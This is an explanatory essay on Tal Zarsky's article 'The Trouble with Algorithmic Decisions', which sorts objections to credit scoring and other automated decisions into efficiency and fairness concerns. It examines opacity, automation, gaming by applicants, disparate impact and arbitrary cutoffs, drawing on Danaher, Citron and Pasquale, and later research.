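# Tal Zarsky's "The Trouble with Algorithmic Decisions": efficiency and fairness objections to automated decision-making

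## The article, its origins and its framework

An algorithmic decision is one that an organisation makes about a person wholly or largely on the basis of a computed score or classification. Banks make such decisions about loan applicants, and landlords about prospective tenants. Critics complain that the scores are inaccurate, that they hurt minorities, that outsiders cannot check them, and that nobody listens to the person concerned. In *The Trouble with Algorithmic Decisions* (2016), Tal Zarsky, a law professor at the University of Haifa, sorts these complaints into concerns about efficiency and concerns about fairness. He then asks how far two features of algorithmic decisions, opacity and automation, make each concern worse. A decision is opaque when affected people or overseers cannot see how it came about, and automated when it is made with little or no human involvement.

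The article is short, at 15 pages in the peer-reviewed journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. Zarsky wrote it for policy makers and scholars, and his abstract gives the aim as "separating the wheat from the chaff". He also refers to the problems that algorithmic processes "assumedly" generate, so he is examining which complaints hold up rather than condemning scoring. The philosopher John Danaher (2016), who summarized the article objection by objection on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reports that Zarsky thinks his two categories cover the main areas of concern but are not exhaustive.

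### From a conference to a special issue

The article appeared in a special issue on governing algorithms. Jaton and Vinck (2022) note in *Politicizing algorithms by other means* that the issue grew out of a conference held three years earlier. New York University's Information Law Institute and media department ran the conference, titled "Governing Algorithms", on 16 and 17 May 2013. In *Governance by algorithms*, Musiani (2013), who attended, interpreted the conference's title as deliberately ambiguous, since algorithms govern people and people may wish to govern algorithms.

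On the second day, four speakers each presented a paper, and two discussants responded to each. According to the programme, New York University's *Governing Algorithms* (2013), Zarsky and Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist then at IBM Research, were the discussants for Frank Pasquale, a law professor then at Seton Hall. The conference report that NYU Law published that June says Pasquale looked at consumer credit scoring, financial modelling and high-frequency trading, and challenged advocates of algorithmic finance to justify features of its use. Hardt was blunter in *Occupy algorithms* (2013), a blog post about the conference. As Hardt understood Pasquale, the financial industry had abused algorithms to justify arbitrary and often unfair practices and to evade regulation. Many of Pasquale's examples came from credit scoring, and he blamed its failure largely on a lack of transparency.

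Both accounts of Zarsky's reply are brief. NYU Law called it a critique that drew on law and economic analysis. Hardt found the argument from transparency "intuitively compelling" but credited Zarsky with "some excellent counter arguments", then turned to the industry's claim that people would manipulate a score if they knew how it worked (known as gaming). These accounts are thin evidence of what Zarsky argued that day, but they fit the later article, which gives efficiency, a central concern of economic analysis, its own heading and examines transparency as a remedy without assuming its value. Zarsky and Pasquale continued to disagree in print in a 2014 exchange that also involved the law professor Danielle Citron.

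The special issue went online in October 2015, when the conference's website, Governing Algorithms (2015), announced it. The article is dated January 2016, but Danaher cites it as a 2015 work because the issue went online that year. All six authors in the issue, who did not include Pasquale, had taken part in the conference.

Zarsky's article is a slightly odd fit for the special issue. The conference organisers had asked what people mean by "algorithms" at all. In their discussion paper, *Governing Algorithms*, Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz (2013) set out to "trouble the coherence of the algorithm as an analytical category". Ziewitz then wrote the special issue's editorial essay, in which, according to Jaton and Vinck, he described public debate about algorithms as a drama that keeps starting over. Writers present algorithms as powerful, which prompts calls for regulation. Would-be regulators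 then find that they cannot make sense of the algorithms, which makes the algorithms seem even more powerful.

Zarsky's abstract begins with the policy complaints and does not define "algorithm." The word covers so much that an analysis of algorithmic decisions might be about nothing in particular. Danaher illustrates this with a shopper choosing food, who turns inputs (hunger, money, taste) into an output (a purchase) and so makes a decision that is, in a trivial sense, algorithmic. The framework can still work without a good definition because it depends on opacity and automation, and one can ask how opaque and how automated any decision is.

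### How a credit score works

Zarsky applies the framework to credit scoring, one kind of algorithmic decision. A credit score is a number computed from a person's financial and other data to predict whether they will repay a loan.

The data come mostly from lenders. Banks and card companies tell credit bureaus how their customers have paid, and the bureaus assemble a file, the credit report, on each person. Consumers generally do not choose to be in the system. The three largest bureaus in the United States are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Cooper (2023), in *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus, Credit Scoring, and Related Policy Issues*, a briefing for the US Congress, explains that lenders choose whether to report and to which bureaus, so two bureaus are likely to hold different files on the same person. The files record loans, applications for credit, debts in collection and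 bankruptcies, but generally leave out income, assets, race and religion.

A scoring model then turns the file into a number. The US Federal Trade Commission's consumer guide *Credit Scores* describes how a company builds one. It draws a random sample of its customers, analyses the sample for characteristics that go with risk, and gives each characteristic a weight according to how strongly it predicts who will be a good risk. In the simplest case the result is a weighted sum:

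score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a measured characteristic of the person, such as the number of late payments, and each w is the weight of that characteristic. To score a new applicant, a computer fills in the x's from the applicant's file and adds up the terms.

In *What is a credit score?*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, says that scores usually reflect factors including the person's record of paying bills, current debt, the number, type and age of loan accounts, the share of available credit in use, new applications, and any foreclosure or bankruptcy. Most scores fall between 300 and 850. No one has a single correct score. Cooper notes that each scoring firm decides which information to include and how to weight it, with some counting recent events more heavily, and that the customer who orders the score sometimes gives instructions about the weights.

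Lenders use credit scores to decide whether to lend, at what interest rate and up to what limit. Landlords and insurers also use the scores, and employers may look at the credit reports behind them.

Credit scoring is a good test case partly because the stakes are high. In *The Credit Scoring Conundrum*, Pasquale writes that a bad score may cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars and that the formula is a trade secret. Danaher describes the FICO score, the most popular in the United States when he wrote, as proprietary and sometimes decisive for whether a person gets credit at all. There is also a serious case for such scores, since they are quick and cheap and draw on more information than a loan officer could usefully combine. A credit score also makes a fairly definite prediction about whether a borrower will repay, whereas an employer who scores job applicants must first decide what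 counts as a good employee. This difference is also a reason for caution in applying conclusions about credit to other fields.

FICO's position has weakened since then. US lenders that sell their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored buyers of home loans, can now choose between the Classic FICO score and a rival, VantageScore 4.0. Rodriguez (2026), in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*, cites company figures that VantageScore 4.0 accounted for more than 20% of the mortgages securitized (bundled for sale to investors) in October 2026, up from 5% in September. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use the same grid to set their upfront fees for either score. A borrower whose two scores differ can therefore face different prices for the same loan, depending only on which score the lender picks.

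### Two problems and two attributes

Efficiency-based objections concern accuracy. The makers of scoring systems say their products predict better than human decision-makers, and critics reply that they do not, or not well enough to justify their use. Fairness-based objections hold that a system wrongs people, which it can do even if it is accurate overall. Danaher distinguishes substantive unfairness, which lies in outcomes such as a system's different effects on different groups, from procedural unfairness, which lies in how the process treats the people it affects.

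A decision process can meet one of the two standards, efficiency and fairness, and fail the other. A bank that handed out loans by lottery would give every applicant the same chance without predicting who would repay. A bank that predicted repayment very accurately might still refuse to tell applicants why it turned them down.

Human decisions can also be inefficient or unfair. A bank manager's hunch, for example, can be wrong or prejudiced. Danaher concedes that the answer to what is special about algorithmic decisions "might be 'nothing'". Zarsky therefore needs a second dimension, which covers the attributes of algorithmic decision-making that might make these familiar problems worse.

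Opacity has two main sources, and they call for different remedies. The first is secrecy, where someone knows how the system works but will not disclose it, or is legally protected from having to. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Problem of Opacity*, published by SCL, a British society for technology law, gives the usual motives as protecting intellectual property and preventing gaming. The second source is complexity, where people may be able to inspect the workings and still not understand them. A reviewer of Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015) recounts the book's leading example, the computer models that no individual analyst could understand, used for mortgage-backed securities in the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

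A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure. That would be enough for a weighted sum of ten factors, because anyone with basic arithmetic could then check a score by hand, but disclosing a very complex model would do little to help most readers understand it. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Burrell also distinguishes opacity caused by the character and scale of machine learning (programs that derive their own rules from data) from opacity caused by readers' lack of technical training. The distinction is useful in practice because an expert adviser can help with a lack of training but may be no help with a model that experts don't understand either.

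Automation concerns who makes the decision, and it comes in degrees. A computer may refuse an application by itself, or a loan officer may see the score and make the final decision. Even in a fully automated system, people choose the data, the weights and the cut-off, but nobody judges the particular applicant.

Because the two attributes so often occur together, it is easy to blame one for the effects of the other. But a loan officer who refuses an applicant for reasons that he keeps to himself has made an opaque decision with no automation in it. And if a bank publishes a simple formula and lets a computer apply it, the decisions are automated and anyone can follow them. Zarsky's abstract accordingly calls for "a distinct discussion" of all four factors. Crossing the two problems with the two attributes gives four cells:

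| | Opacity | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency** | Mistakes may persist because outsiders cannot inspect the data or the formula. | Mistakes may persist because no person reviews the individual result. |
| **Fairness** | People may suffer unfair treatment and have no means of showing it. | People may face a judgement in which no other person took part. |

The cells matter for policy because disclosure rules address the problems in the left-hand column, while rules requiring a human decision-maker address those in the right. The columns are not wholly independent, however. An official has little basis for reviewing a score that nobody can explain, so requiring human review may achieve little while the score stays opaque.

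### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. Her score is 598, the bank lends only to people who score above 620, and a computer compares the two numbers and sends her a refusal. The firm that produced the score keeps its formula secret.

"The Trouble with Algorithmic Decisions" first takes up efficiency and opacity. For example, a bank customer's credit report might list as late a payment that she says she made on time. She can obtain the report and see the entry, but neither she nor the bank can see how many points it took off her score. If the score misjudges her, it is unclear whether anyone could find out.

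The cell for efficiency and automation concerns whether predictions about a loan applicant become worse or better without a human judge. A loan officer might have learned that the applicant had just started a better-paid job, which her file would probably not show, but might also have been biased against her because of her accent.

To illustrate the concerns about fairness and opacity, suppose a bank's score works well across its customers as a whole. The bank refuses a woman a loan but grants one to a neighbour who applied in the same week and whose record looks just like hers. How can she learn whether there was a good reason for the difference?

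The remaining pairing is fairness and automation. Suppose that this time the bank's prediction is correct, and the bank shows the applicant the whole formula so that she understands exactly why she fell short. Has the bank still wronged her by refusing her before she could put her case to a person?

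## Efficiency objections: accuracy, comparison and disclosure

According to Danaher's IEET summary of Zarsky, critics who call credit scores inaccurate usually mean one of two things. The first is that a person's file contains false or misleading entries. The second is that the scores predict poorly even when the entries are true, because future behaviour is hard to foresee and past behaviour can lead a model to a wrong prediction. Danaher's example is a system that treated people who sought more information about their mortgages as credit risks, when they may simply have been prudent. He also cites the notoriously bad ratings that Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave to bonds before the 2008 crisis, but these are weak evidence about consumer scores because the agencies were rating securities.

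### Where the errors come from

A third fault can lie in the choice of outcome to predict. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, point out that entries in a file stand in for what a person did, and that a computed prediction stands in for what the person will do. The predicted outcome also stands in for something, namely whatever the decision-maker cares about. Banks often count default or late payment within a fixed period as credit risk, as Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) note in *The Algorithm Game*. A borrower who pays late every January, but always pays the late fee, is a bad risk by that measure even if the bank makes money on her. Better data and a better model would not fix this, because they would only predict her lateness more reliably.

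Opacity makes all of these faults harder to find. An applicant can see a false entry in her credit report, even if she can't see how it affected her. A bad inference is harder to challenge. If she doesn't know that the model penalises people for asking about mortgages, she can't object that the penalty is silly.

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that an applicant can tell a loan officer about an error in her file, but an automated process may give her no chance to report it. They also describe software that determined whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor entered that an amputee had none. The assessor was present, but could only fill in the boxes that the software provided.

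### Do the errors cancel out?

According to Danaher, Zarsky thinks both efficiency arguments are fairly weak. One of his three answers is that errors may be corrected over time or in aggregate, because accurate information from other sources can outweigh a misleading entry. Zarsky adds that this needs continuing research, since neither theory nor anecdote can establish whether a given system is accurate.

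Errors can cancel out within one person's file or across many people. A late payment recorded by mistake does little damage among 200 correct entries, but it may do a great deal among five. A bank that overestimates the risk of some borrowers and underestimates the risk of others may still forecast its total losses well, which helps the bank but not an applicant it wrongly refused.

Aggregate figures can also hide who is affected by the errors. Suppose a loan officer misjudges 200 of 1,000 applicants, with the errors spread evenly across the group, and a score gets only 150 wrong. But 90 of those 150 are among the 200 applicants with short credit histories.

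| | Loan officer's errors | Score's errors |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applicants | 200 (20%) | 150 (15%) |
| 200 with short histories | 40 (20%) | 90 (45%) |
| 800 with longer histories | 160 (20%) | 60 (7.5%) |

The bank and most applicants do better with the score, but people with short credit histories face more than twice the error rate they faced with the loan officer.

Something like this happens in practice, although the measured gaps are smaller. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used the TransUnion credit reports of 50 million anonymized US consumers from 2009 to 2017 to test how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so they checked whether applicants, accepted or rejected, fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans,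 in the two years after applying.

Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above a randomly chosen one who defaults. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. Thin credit files explained a large part of both gaps. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two.

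Blattner and Nelson found that differences in applicants' credit files (few entries, past defaults, only one kind of loan) explained about half of the gap. They also tested whether the model was at fault, perhaps because it learned mostly from richer white borrowers. Using the records of 364,979 applicants, they built their own models, training separate ones for each group and then reweighting the data so that each group counted equally. Neither change narrowed the gap much. Adding records from payday lenders, which do not report to the main bureaus, did not narrow it either.

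Noise of this kind can lead to a refusal even when the score is not biased against anyone. In the paper's model of a mortgage lender, the lender knows how precise each applicant's score is and trusts it accordingly. If the score is the lender's only information, its estimate is a weighted average:

estimated risk = (h × s + h₀ × μ) / (h + h₀)

Here s is the risk that the score indicates, μ is the average risk in the applicant's group, h is the precision of the score, and h₀ is larger the more alike the group's members are. In an invented example, two women's scores both indicate a risk of 4, the average in each woman's group is 10, and the bank lends to anyone whose estimated risk is below 6. If h is three times h₀ for the first woman, the bank estimates her risk at (3 × 4 + 10) / 4 = 5.5 and lends. If h equals h₀ for the second woman, the bank estimates her risk at (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 and refuses.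 She may be just as safe a borrower, but her score is too imprecise for the bank to tell.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gaps in approval rates, and in the misallocation of credit, by roughly half. This is a rough estimate, because it comes from a simulation and they inferred who belonged to a minority from names and addresses. They also suggest that the problem can perpetuate itself, because a person who can't get credit adds little to her file and so has a less informative score later. This gives serious reason to doubt that errors will correct themselves over time.

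### Compared with what?

Zarsky next argues that an inaccurate score may still be acceptable if bank employees who rely on their own impressions make more mistakes. Danaher agrees that any policy should be compared with the status quo and with other reasonable options. Bambauer and Zarsky later went further, arguing that anyone who sorts applicants by a quality that can't be observed, such as future repayment, must rely on indirect signs of it. The only alternative is something like a lottery. Human judges also use such signs, but less consistently, so an applicant's result depends on who assesses her and when.

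But Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that a lone employee's judgement is usually the wrong comparison. Organisations seldom leave decisions about credit, jobs or college places to one person's discretion. They use bureaucracies, with formal rules and several people in defined roles, which they adopted partly because individuals were arbitrary and inconsistent. Bureaucracies can be capricious too, so they often include safeguards, such as a chance to challenge and correct a decision. Replacing the whole bureaucracy with a score may remove those safeguards.

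This can change the result of the comparison. Suppose that staff who apply the bank's written rules get 180 of the 1,000 applicants wrong, and an appeals desk then corrects 40 of those mistakes. That leaves 140, slightly fewer than the score's 150. But the bank could also let applicants appeal the score, and if the desk caught 40 mistakes there too, only 110 would remain. So the objection is a stronger argument against removing appeals through automation than against scoring. The desk would probably catch fewer than 40 if the score were opaque.

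Written rules also don't always do what their makers want. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on housing assistance, where housing authorities gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rents, even though helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic purpose. The makers of a predictive model at least have to state what they are predicting, so others can measure how well it does. On accuracy alone, Zarsky's answer seems right as a method, but it doesn't guarantee that the score will be more accurate than the alternative.

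### Disclosure and gaming

The remaining answer is that disclosure could make scores more accurate. The law could let people inspect and challenge the data about them, and perhaps even the source code. Danaher reports that Zarsky is only half convinced by this. Many people already have the right to check the information behind their credit scores but don't use it, and greater transparency might help people game the system.

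The first doubt is weaker than it looks. People may neglect their access rights because they can't tell which errors matter, and more disclosure would then give them a reason to look. Even so, individual access could not have uncovered the pattern that Blattner and Nelson found. Each thin file may be correct, and the problem appears only when someone compares many people's scores with what they later did. That calls for disclosure to researchers or regulators, who don't depend on consumers to check their own files.

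Hardt gave a simple example of gaming in *Occupy algorithms*. He had once read that the number of books in a family's home is a good predictor of a child's success in high school. Suppose a school therefore counts books as part of its entrance test. Parents find out and, since books are cheap, buy several shelves of them. The children are no better prepared, but nearly every home now has many books, so the count no longer separates strong pupils from weak ones. The parents haven't lied, because they do own the books. Hardt connected this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. He noted that the law doesn't apply to a program that classifies rocks, because rocks don't respond to being classified.

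Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming as a deliberate change in behaviour that alters an algorithm's estimate without altering the quality that the algorithm is meant to estimate. Someone who takes up running to please a health insurer is not gaming, but someone who straps his fitness tracker to his dog is. They distinguish four moves:

- *Avoidance* is staying out of the system's reach, as smugglers do when they keep off roads with checkpoints.
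- *Altered conduct* is doing something different so that the data look better. A borrower whose lender tracks her phone might leave it at home when she visits a casino.
- *Altered input* is false reporting.
- *Obfuscation* is flooding the system with misleading signals, for example by recruiting many people to check in falsely at a place that lowers scores.

Designers can counter gaming by keeping the formula secret, making it more complex, changing it often or collecting more data. They can also rely on traits that are hard to change, such as postcode or occupation, though this may shift errors onto people who live in poor neighbourhoods or do manual work. Frequent changes deter casual gamers but favour those with the resources to keep up. Bambauer and Zarsky doubt that any countermove will restore the accuracy a system would have had without gaming. They think the useful comparison is between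 whole systems, human or automated, after counting the errors that gaming causes in each. Opacity hides mistakes from critics, but on this view it is also useful because it hides the formula from gamers.

Cofone and Strandburg think that companies and governments too readily use the threat of gaming as an excuse for secrecy. They argue that disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming only if four conditions hold. The signs the decision-maker uses must be only loosely related to what it wants to know. The disclosure must concern things applicants can change. Changing them must be worth the effort and expense, including that of changing several at once if the formula combines them. And the change must improve applicants' scores without making them more deserving of a good decision.

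Disclosure can also be partial. A lender can list the factors in a score but withhold their weights, which gives critics useful information without helping people game the score much. Cofone and Strandburg say that Canadian banks have had open criteria for assessing mortgage risk since 2008 with no apparent gaming, because people can't easily fake income, employment or liquid assets. They add that a lender worried about gaming can often find a better predictor, and that a lender with a weak predictor has its own reasons to prefer secrecy.

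Bambauer and Zarsky count it as gaming when would-be home buyers start using credit cards and dutifully paying them off, because they think this doesn't make anyone a more responsible debtor. Cofone and Strandburg, by contrast, describe a would-be borrower who learns what raises a credit score and starts paying her debts on time, and they call the disclosure a "tutorial in good financial behaviour". The examples differ a little, but both raise the question of whether people who adopt these habits for the sake of a score default less often afterwards. If they do, publishing the factors makes borrowers more reliable as well as raising their scores. Neither article measures this, so the case for secrecy in credit scoring rests on less evidence than its defenders suggest.

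### Who pays when lenders guard against gaming

In 2013 Hardt asked whether a learning algorithm could be provably robust to manipulation. By 2016 he and his colleagues had shown that a designer who anticipates people's responses can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy, under certain assumptions about how difficult or expensive gaming is. Researchers call the problem of designing for these responses strategic classification. This result concerned the institution's accuracy, and later researchers studied how the precautions burden everyone else.

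In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt (2018) modelled an institution that publishes its rule and people who then change their features if acceptance is worth the money or effort. They defined the "social burden" as the average money or effort a deserving person would have to spend to be sure of acceptance, and proved that any gain in accuracy from guarding against gaming increases this burden.

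For example, suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose chance of repaying is at least 50%, and sets its cutoff there. Applicants can make themselves look safer than they are, but each percentage point of false improvement costs them a tenth of what the loan is worth to them. Nobody will pay for more than ten points, so everyone from 40% upwards gets a loan. If the bank raises the cutoff to 60%, only people at 50% or above can reach it, and the bank's decisions are exactly right. But an applicant at 55%, who qualified honestly under the old cutoff, must now spend half of what the loan is worth to her on looking like a 60% applicant.

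Gaming is a worse problem when it is harder for some people than for others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) models an advantaged and a disadvantaged group who face the same published rule. It finds that the institution's best rule wrongly admits some members of the advantaged group and wrongly excludes some members of the disadvantaged one. In the example, suppose that false improvement is twice as hard for the disadvantaged group, so that its members can add only five points. No single bar is then right for both groups. A bar at 60% excludes disadvantaged applicants between 50% and 55%, who deserve loans, while a bar at 55% treats them correctly but admits advantaged applicants from 45% upwards.

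Hu and colleagues proved that subsidies meant to help the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off and benefit only the institution. Suppose the bank had set its bar at 55% and a subsidy then halves the disadvantaged group's costs. The bank raises the bar to 60% because that level now sorts both groups correctly. Every disadvantaged applicant who can get a loan could have got one before, and many now pay more to qualify. An applicant at 55%, for instance, used to pay nothing and now pays half the value of her loan. Advantaged applicants are also worse off under the higher bar.

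These theorems assume that people know the rule exactly and respond to it perfectly, which Milli and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in practice. The models also assume that the changes people make are worthless as evidence of merit, so they can show who bears the burden if gaming is a real problem, but not how common gaming is. Milli and colleagues illustrated their trade-off with FICO data, and they note that even creditworthy Americans routinely do artificial things to raise their scores, such as opening a certain number of credit lines within a certain period.

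Later researchers have looked for ways to share the burden between decision-makers and the people they judge. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) presents a training method that lets a designer choose how much accuracy to trade for better social outcomes. In a numerical illustration in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024), a decision-maker who put more weight on accepting qualified people reduced both unfairness and manipulation, with only a slight loss to itself. But a lender still has a reason to avoid even a slight loss if outsiders cannot see which rule it chose.

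## Fairness objections: wealth transfers, arbitrariness and autonomy

A lender can predict defaults well and still treat borrowers unfairly. According to Danaher's IEET summary, Zarsky sorts the fairness objections into three groups. Algorithmic decisions may move wealth (money or opportunities) to people who do not deserve it, may single someone out for no good reason, or may fail to respect people's autonomy, meaning their right to run their own lives.

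### From borrowers to lenders

A credit score helps a bank identify people who are likely to struggle with debt. The bank can then turn them away, or it can design a loan that looks attractive to them but favours the bank in the long run, perhaps one with low payments for two years and heavy late fees afterwards.

In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) describe a shift of this kind in the American mortgage market. Lenders had once tried to screen out people who were unlikely to repay. Scores let lenders accept these people and charge them more, and the resulting subprime loans earned enormous fees for middlemen and ruined millions of home buyers. Higher charges can also help cause the default that the score predicted, because the borrower has more to pay.

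Danaher accepts that firms are tempted to exploit customers with or without automation, but thinks that complex and opaque systems may increase the temptation. In 2008, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against CompuCredit, a credit card company that had cut customers' credit using an undisclosed model of their behaviour. The model penalised people for using their cards to pay for things like marriage counselling and tyre repairs. The secrecy helped the company, because customers who had known about the penalties could have paid in cash.

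Disclosure would have helped them, but it does less for a borrower whose loan has bad terms. She may understand her score perfectly and still not see what the late fees will cost her. So transparency is probably not enough here, as Danaher says, and regulators may have to examine how firms use their scores.

### Between borrowers

Some borrowers may also gain at the expense of others. Danaher's example is wealthy people whose advisers help them game the system. If people who paid for help to reach a credit score of 700 default more often than people who earned it, a bank will eventually charge more to everyone with that score.

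Opacity makes good advice more valuable. Citron and Pasquale note that scoring firms disclose the relative weight of some broad categories, but borrowers can't find out whether using 25% of their credit limit is better or worse than using 15%. Such questions have led to dozens of self-help books and a trade in dubious "credit repair".

Zarsky doubts that publishing the formula would put people on equal terms, because those with advisers would also make the best use of what was published. Danaher compares this with the argument for preparing government budgets in secret, which is that well-funded lobbyists would be the first to take advantage if officials released their plans piece by piece.

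The effect of disclosure depends heavily on its form. Citron and Pasquale propose software that shows people how different choices would affect their scores. They imagine a woman with a bill 30 days overdue, who can either take out an expensive payday loan and pay now or work overtime and pay in another 40 days. If her score falls by 100 points once the bill is 60 days late, the loan may be worth it, but if it falls by only five, she should probably wait. A free tool like this would give her some of what a richer borrower buys from an adviser. An adviser could still get more out of the tool than she could, but the gap would be smaller than under secrecy.

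Zarsky also thinks automation could treat rich and poor more fairly. Human decision-makers often favour people who already have money and status, while an applicant's manners or old school can't influence a computer that never meets her. Citron and Pasquale reply that people choose the data and write the programs, so their biases end up in the scores. These points can both be true, since automation removes the prejudice that arises when an official faces an applicant but leaves any prejudice in the data or design. Which kind of prejudice matters more will vary by lender, and outsiders can't find out without access to the results.

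### Away from protected groups

Discrimination law protects certain groups, such as those defined by race, sex or religion. Danaher's summary describes three ways a scoring system could disadvantage these groups, each with a different remedy.

A lender might explicitly use race, deducting points from applicants who belong to a racial minority. Zarsky's answer is to ban this, but the ban is hard to enforce if nobody outside the firm can see the inputs, and other inputs can stand in for race. *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference* (Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer, 2022) discusses the choice between a Mac and a PC, which correlates with both race and class but may also be useful to lenders. The paper cites research in which the gap in default rates between Apple and Android users was as large as the gap between people with a median credit score and those at the 80th percentile.

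The people who build a model may let their prejudices affect what they measure or how they group it, perhaps without noticing. Zarsky wants more scrutiny of the coding process to address this. Citron and Pasquale would give the FTC's technologists both the source code and the programmers' notes. The notes matter because a line of code that adds a variable looks the same whatever the programmer's reason for adding it.

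Disparate impact occurs when a protected group does markedly worse, even if the model ignores the protected trait and nobody intended harm. Citron and Pasquale give the example of a model that assigns low scores to migratory and low-paid service work, when most people who do such work belong to racial minorities. The thin credit files that Blattner and Nelson studied are another example. Reading the code would not reveal either problem, so Zarsky combines transparency with careful studies of how a system works in practice. Citron and Pasquale propose that the FTC regularly run hypothetical applicants through scoring systems.

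Even a good audit may not settle whether a disparity is unfair, because someone still has to decide which disparities a lender may justify. If discrimination has kept people poor, they will pay more bills late, and a model will treat the late payments as neutral evidence. The repayment records that auditors use to check the score then reflect the same discrimination. On the other hand, Bambauer and colleagues point out that income and employment also differ by race, and that banning both from credit scores would transform the credit market. Zarsky adds that any harm to protected groups must be weighed against the chance that a score will spare them the prejudice of human officials.

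Litigation can give outsiders access to a model without making it public. After years in court, the insurer Allstate agreed to a multi-million-dollar settlement with plaintiffs who said its credit scoring had discriminated against about five million African-American and Hispanic customers. Citron and Pasquale report that Allstate also agreed to let the plaintiffs' experts criticise and refine its future models.

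Citron and Pasquale's larger aim was for scoring to respect the values behind due process, the rules a government must follow before it takes something important from someone. They conceded that American law did not impose these duties on FICO or the credit bureaus, which are private companies, but argued that scores have so much power over people's lives that similar protections should apply. They cited Zarsky's earlier work to argue that there is little social risk in officials telling the public what kinds of data a predictive system uses.

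Zarsky responded later that year in *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society* (2014), which concentrated on discrimination. In their reply, *Promoting Innovation While Preventing Discrimination* (2014), Citron and Pasquale said that discrimination was only one of several grounds for their critique, and that existing legal doctrines might not address all of them. This is a fair objection to any defence of scoring that shows only that a score is unbiased, because a score could treat every group equally and still be arbitrary or impossible to challenge.

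### Two points apart

Suppose a bank loses money on a type of loan unless at least 90% of borrowers repay. The repayment rate would be 89.9% among applicants who score 619 and 90.1% among those who score 621, so the bank correctly sets its cutoff at 620. Two neighbours then apply. Their files are the same except that one opened a credit card a month later than the other, and they score 619 and 621. One gets a $20,000 loan and the other gets nothing, although they are almost equally likely to repay.

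In Danaher's own, starker example, two people seem identical, and nothing in their behaviour or data explains why one got a good score and the other a bad one. He treats this as an objection about fairness rather than accuracy because the process may still work well overall. Human officials can be arbitrary too, but he thinks it is usually easier to find out where they went wrong. People may simply trust the result of an opaque, automated system, and disclosure may not help if nobody can trace the cause of the error.

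According to Danaher, Zarsky answers by weighing the harm to one person against the overall gains. A person who loses on one occasion may benefit on nearly all the others. For example, the neighbour who scored 619 might have had cheaper credit for years because lenders could score people quickly.

Zarsky returned to the problem six years later with the law professor Jane Bambauer and the computer scientist Jonathan Mayer. They begin with two neighbours arrested for the same nonviolent crime, and score them with a real tool from Ohio that some Californian counties also used. Both neighbours get two points for being unemployed. One moved house within the past six months and gets a third point, which raises her from low to medium risk. She may stay in custody while her neighbour, who moved a month before her, goes home. The formula is public and doesn't use race or sex, so neither secrecy nor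 discrimination can explain why the result seems unfair.

Bambauer and colleagues object to only some of these jumps. Some occur because a model has learned a chance pattern in its training data, and designers should remove those. Others reflect a real threshold. At the time of their paper, Fannie Mae bought only mortgages whose borrowers had credit scores of at least 620, so a bank had good reason to offer much better terms to someone with a 630 than to someone with a 610.

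Many cases are less clear. In 2019 a husband found that the limit on his new Apple credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed a joint tax return and she had the higher credit score. New York's financial regulator found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or disparate impact. Such gaps could arise because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or because one spouse held several cards and the other held one. Bambauer and colleagues ask whether differences like these could justify such a large gap. They recommend that organisations look for large jumps and investigate them, but not remove them automatically, since smoothing them out can make a system less accurate or unfair in another way.

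They also suggest that firms add intermediate categories. The bank could charge the neighbour at 619 a slightly higher rate instead of refusing him. This seems sensible for two people so close to the cutoff, but it is also a small version of the risk-based pricing that Citron and Pasquale blame for the abuses in subprime lending. If a bank replaces refusals with higher rates, those rates need more supervision.

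Efforts to treat groups equally can create new differences in how similar people are treated. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, note that group and individual fairness are incompatible when designers adjust a scoring model with functions that jump from one probability to another. For example, a bank might equalise approval rates by setting a cutoff of 620 for one group and 600 for another. Two applicants from different groups who both score 610 would then get different decisions.

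### When every lender agrees

A two-point difference looks even less meaningful given how much scores vary between credit bureaus. Citron and Pasquale cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at different bureaus. The neighbour with a 619 might have had a 669 if the bank had asked another bureau. Some of the variation must come from bureaus holding different records, but the borrower doesn't choose which bureau the bank asks. Citron and Pasquale take the variation as evidence that a substantial proportion of scores are arbitrary.

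Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision generally does not wrong anyone. They consider what "arbitrary" could mean. It can't mean that no rule governs the decision, because an algorithm follows rules. If it means that the decision doesn't serve the applicant or the public, the complaint depends on the lender having a duty to serve them, and the wrong would be the breach of that duty. The most plausible remaining meaning is that the lender has chosen a method that serves its own aims badly. The applicant could then complain only if the lender owed her a duty to pursue its own profits more efficiently, which would be a strange duty.

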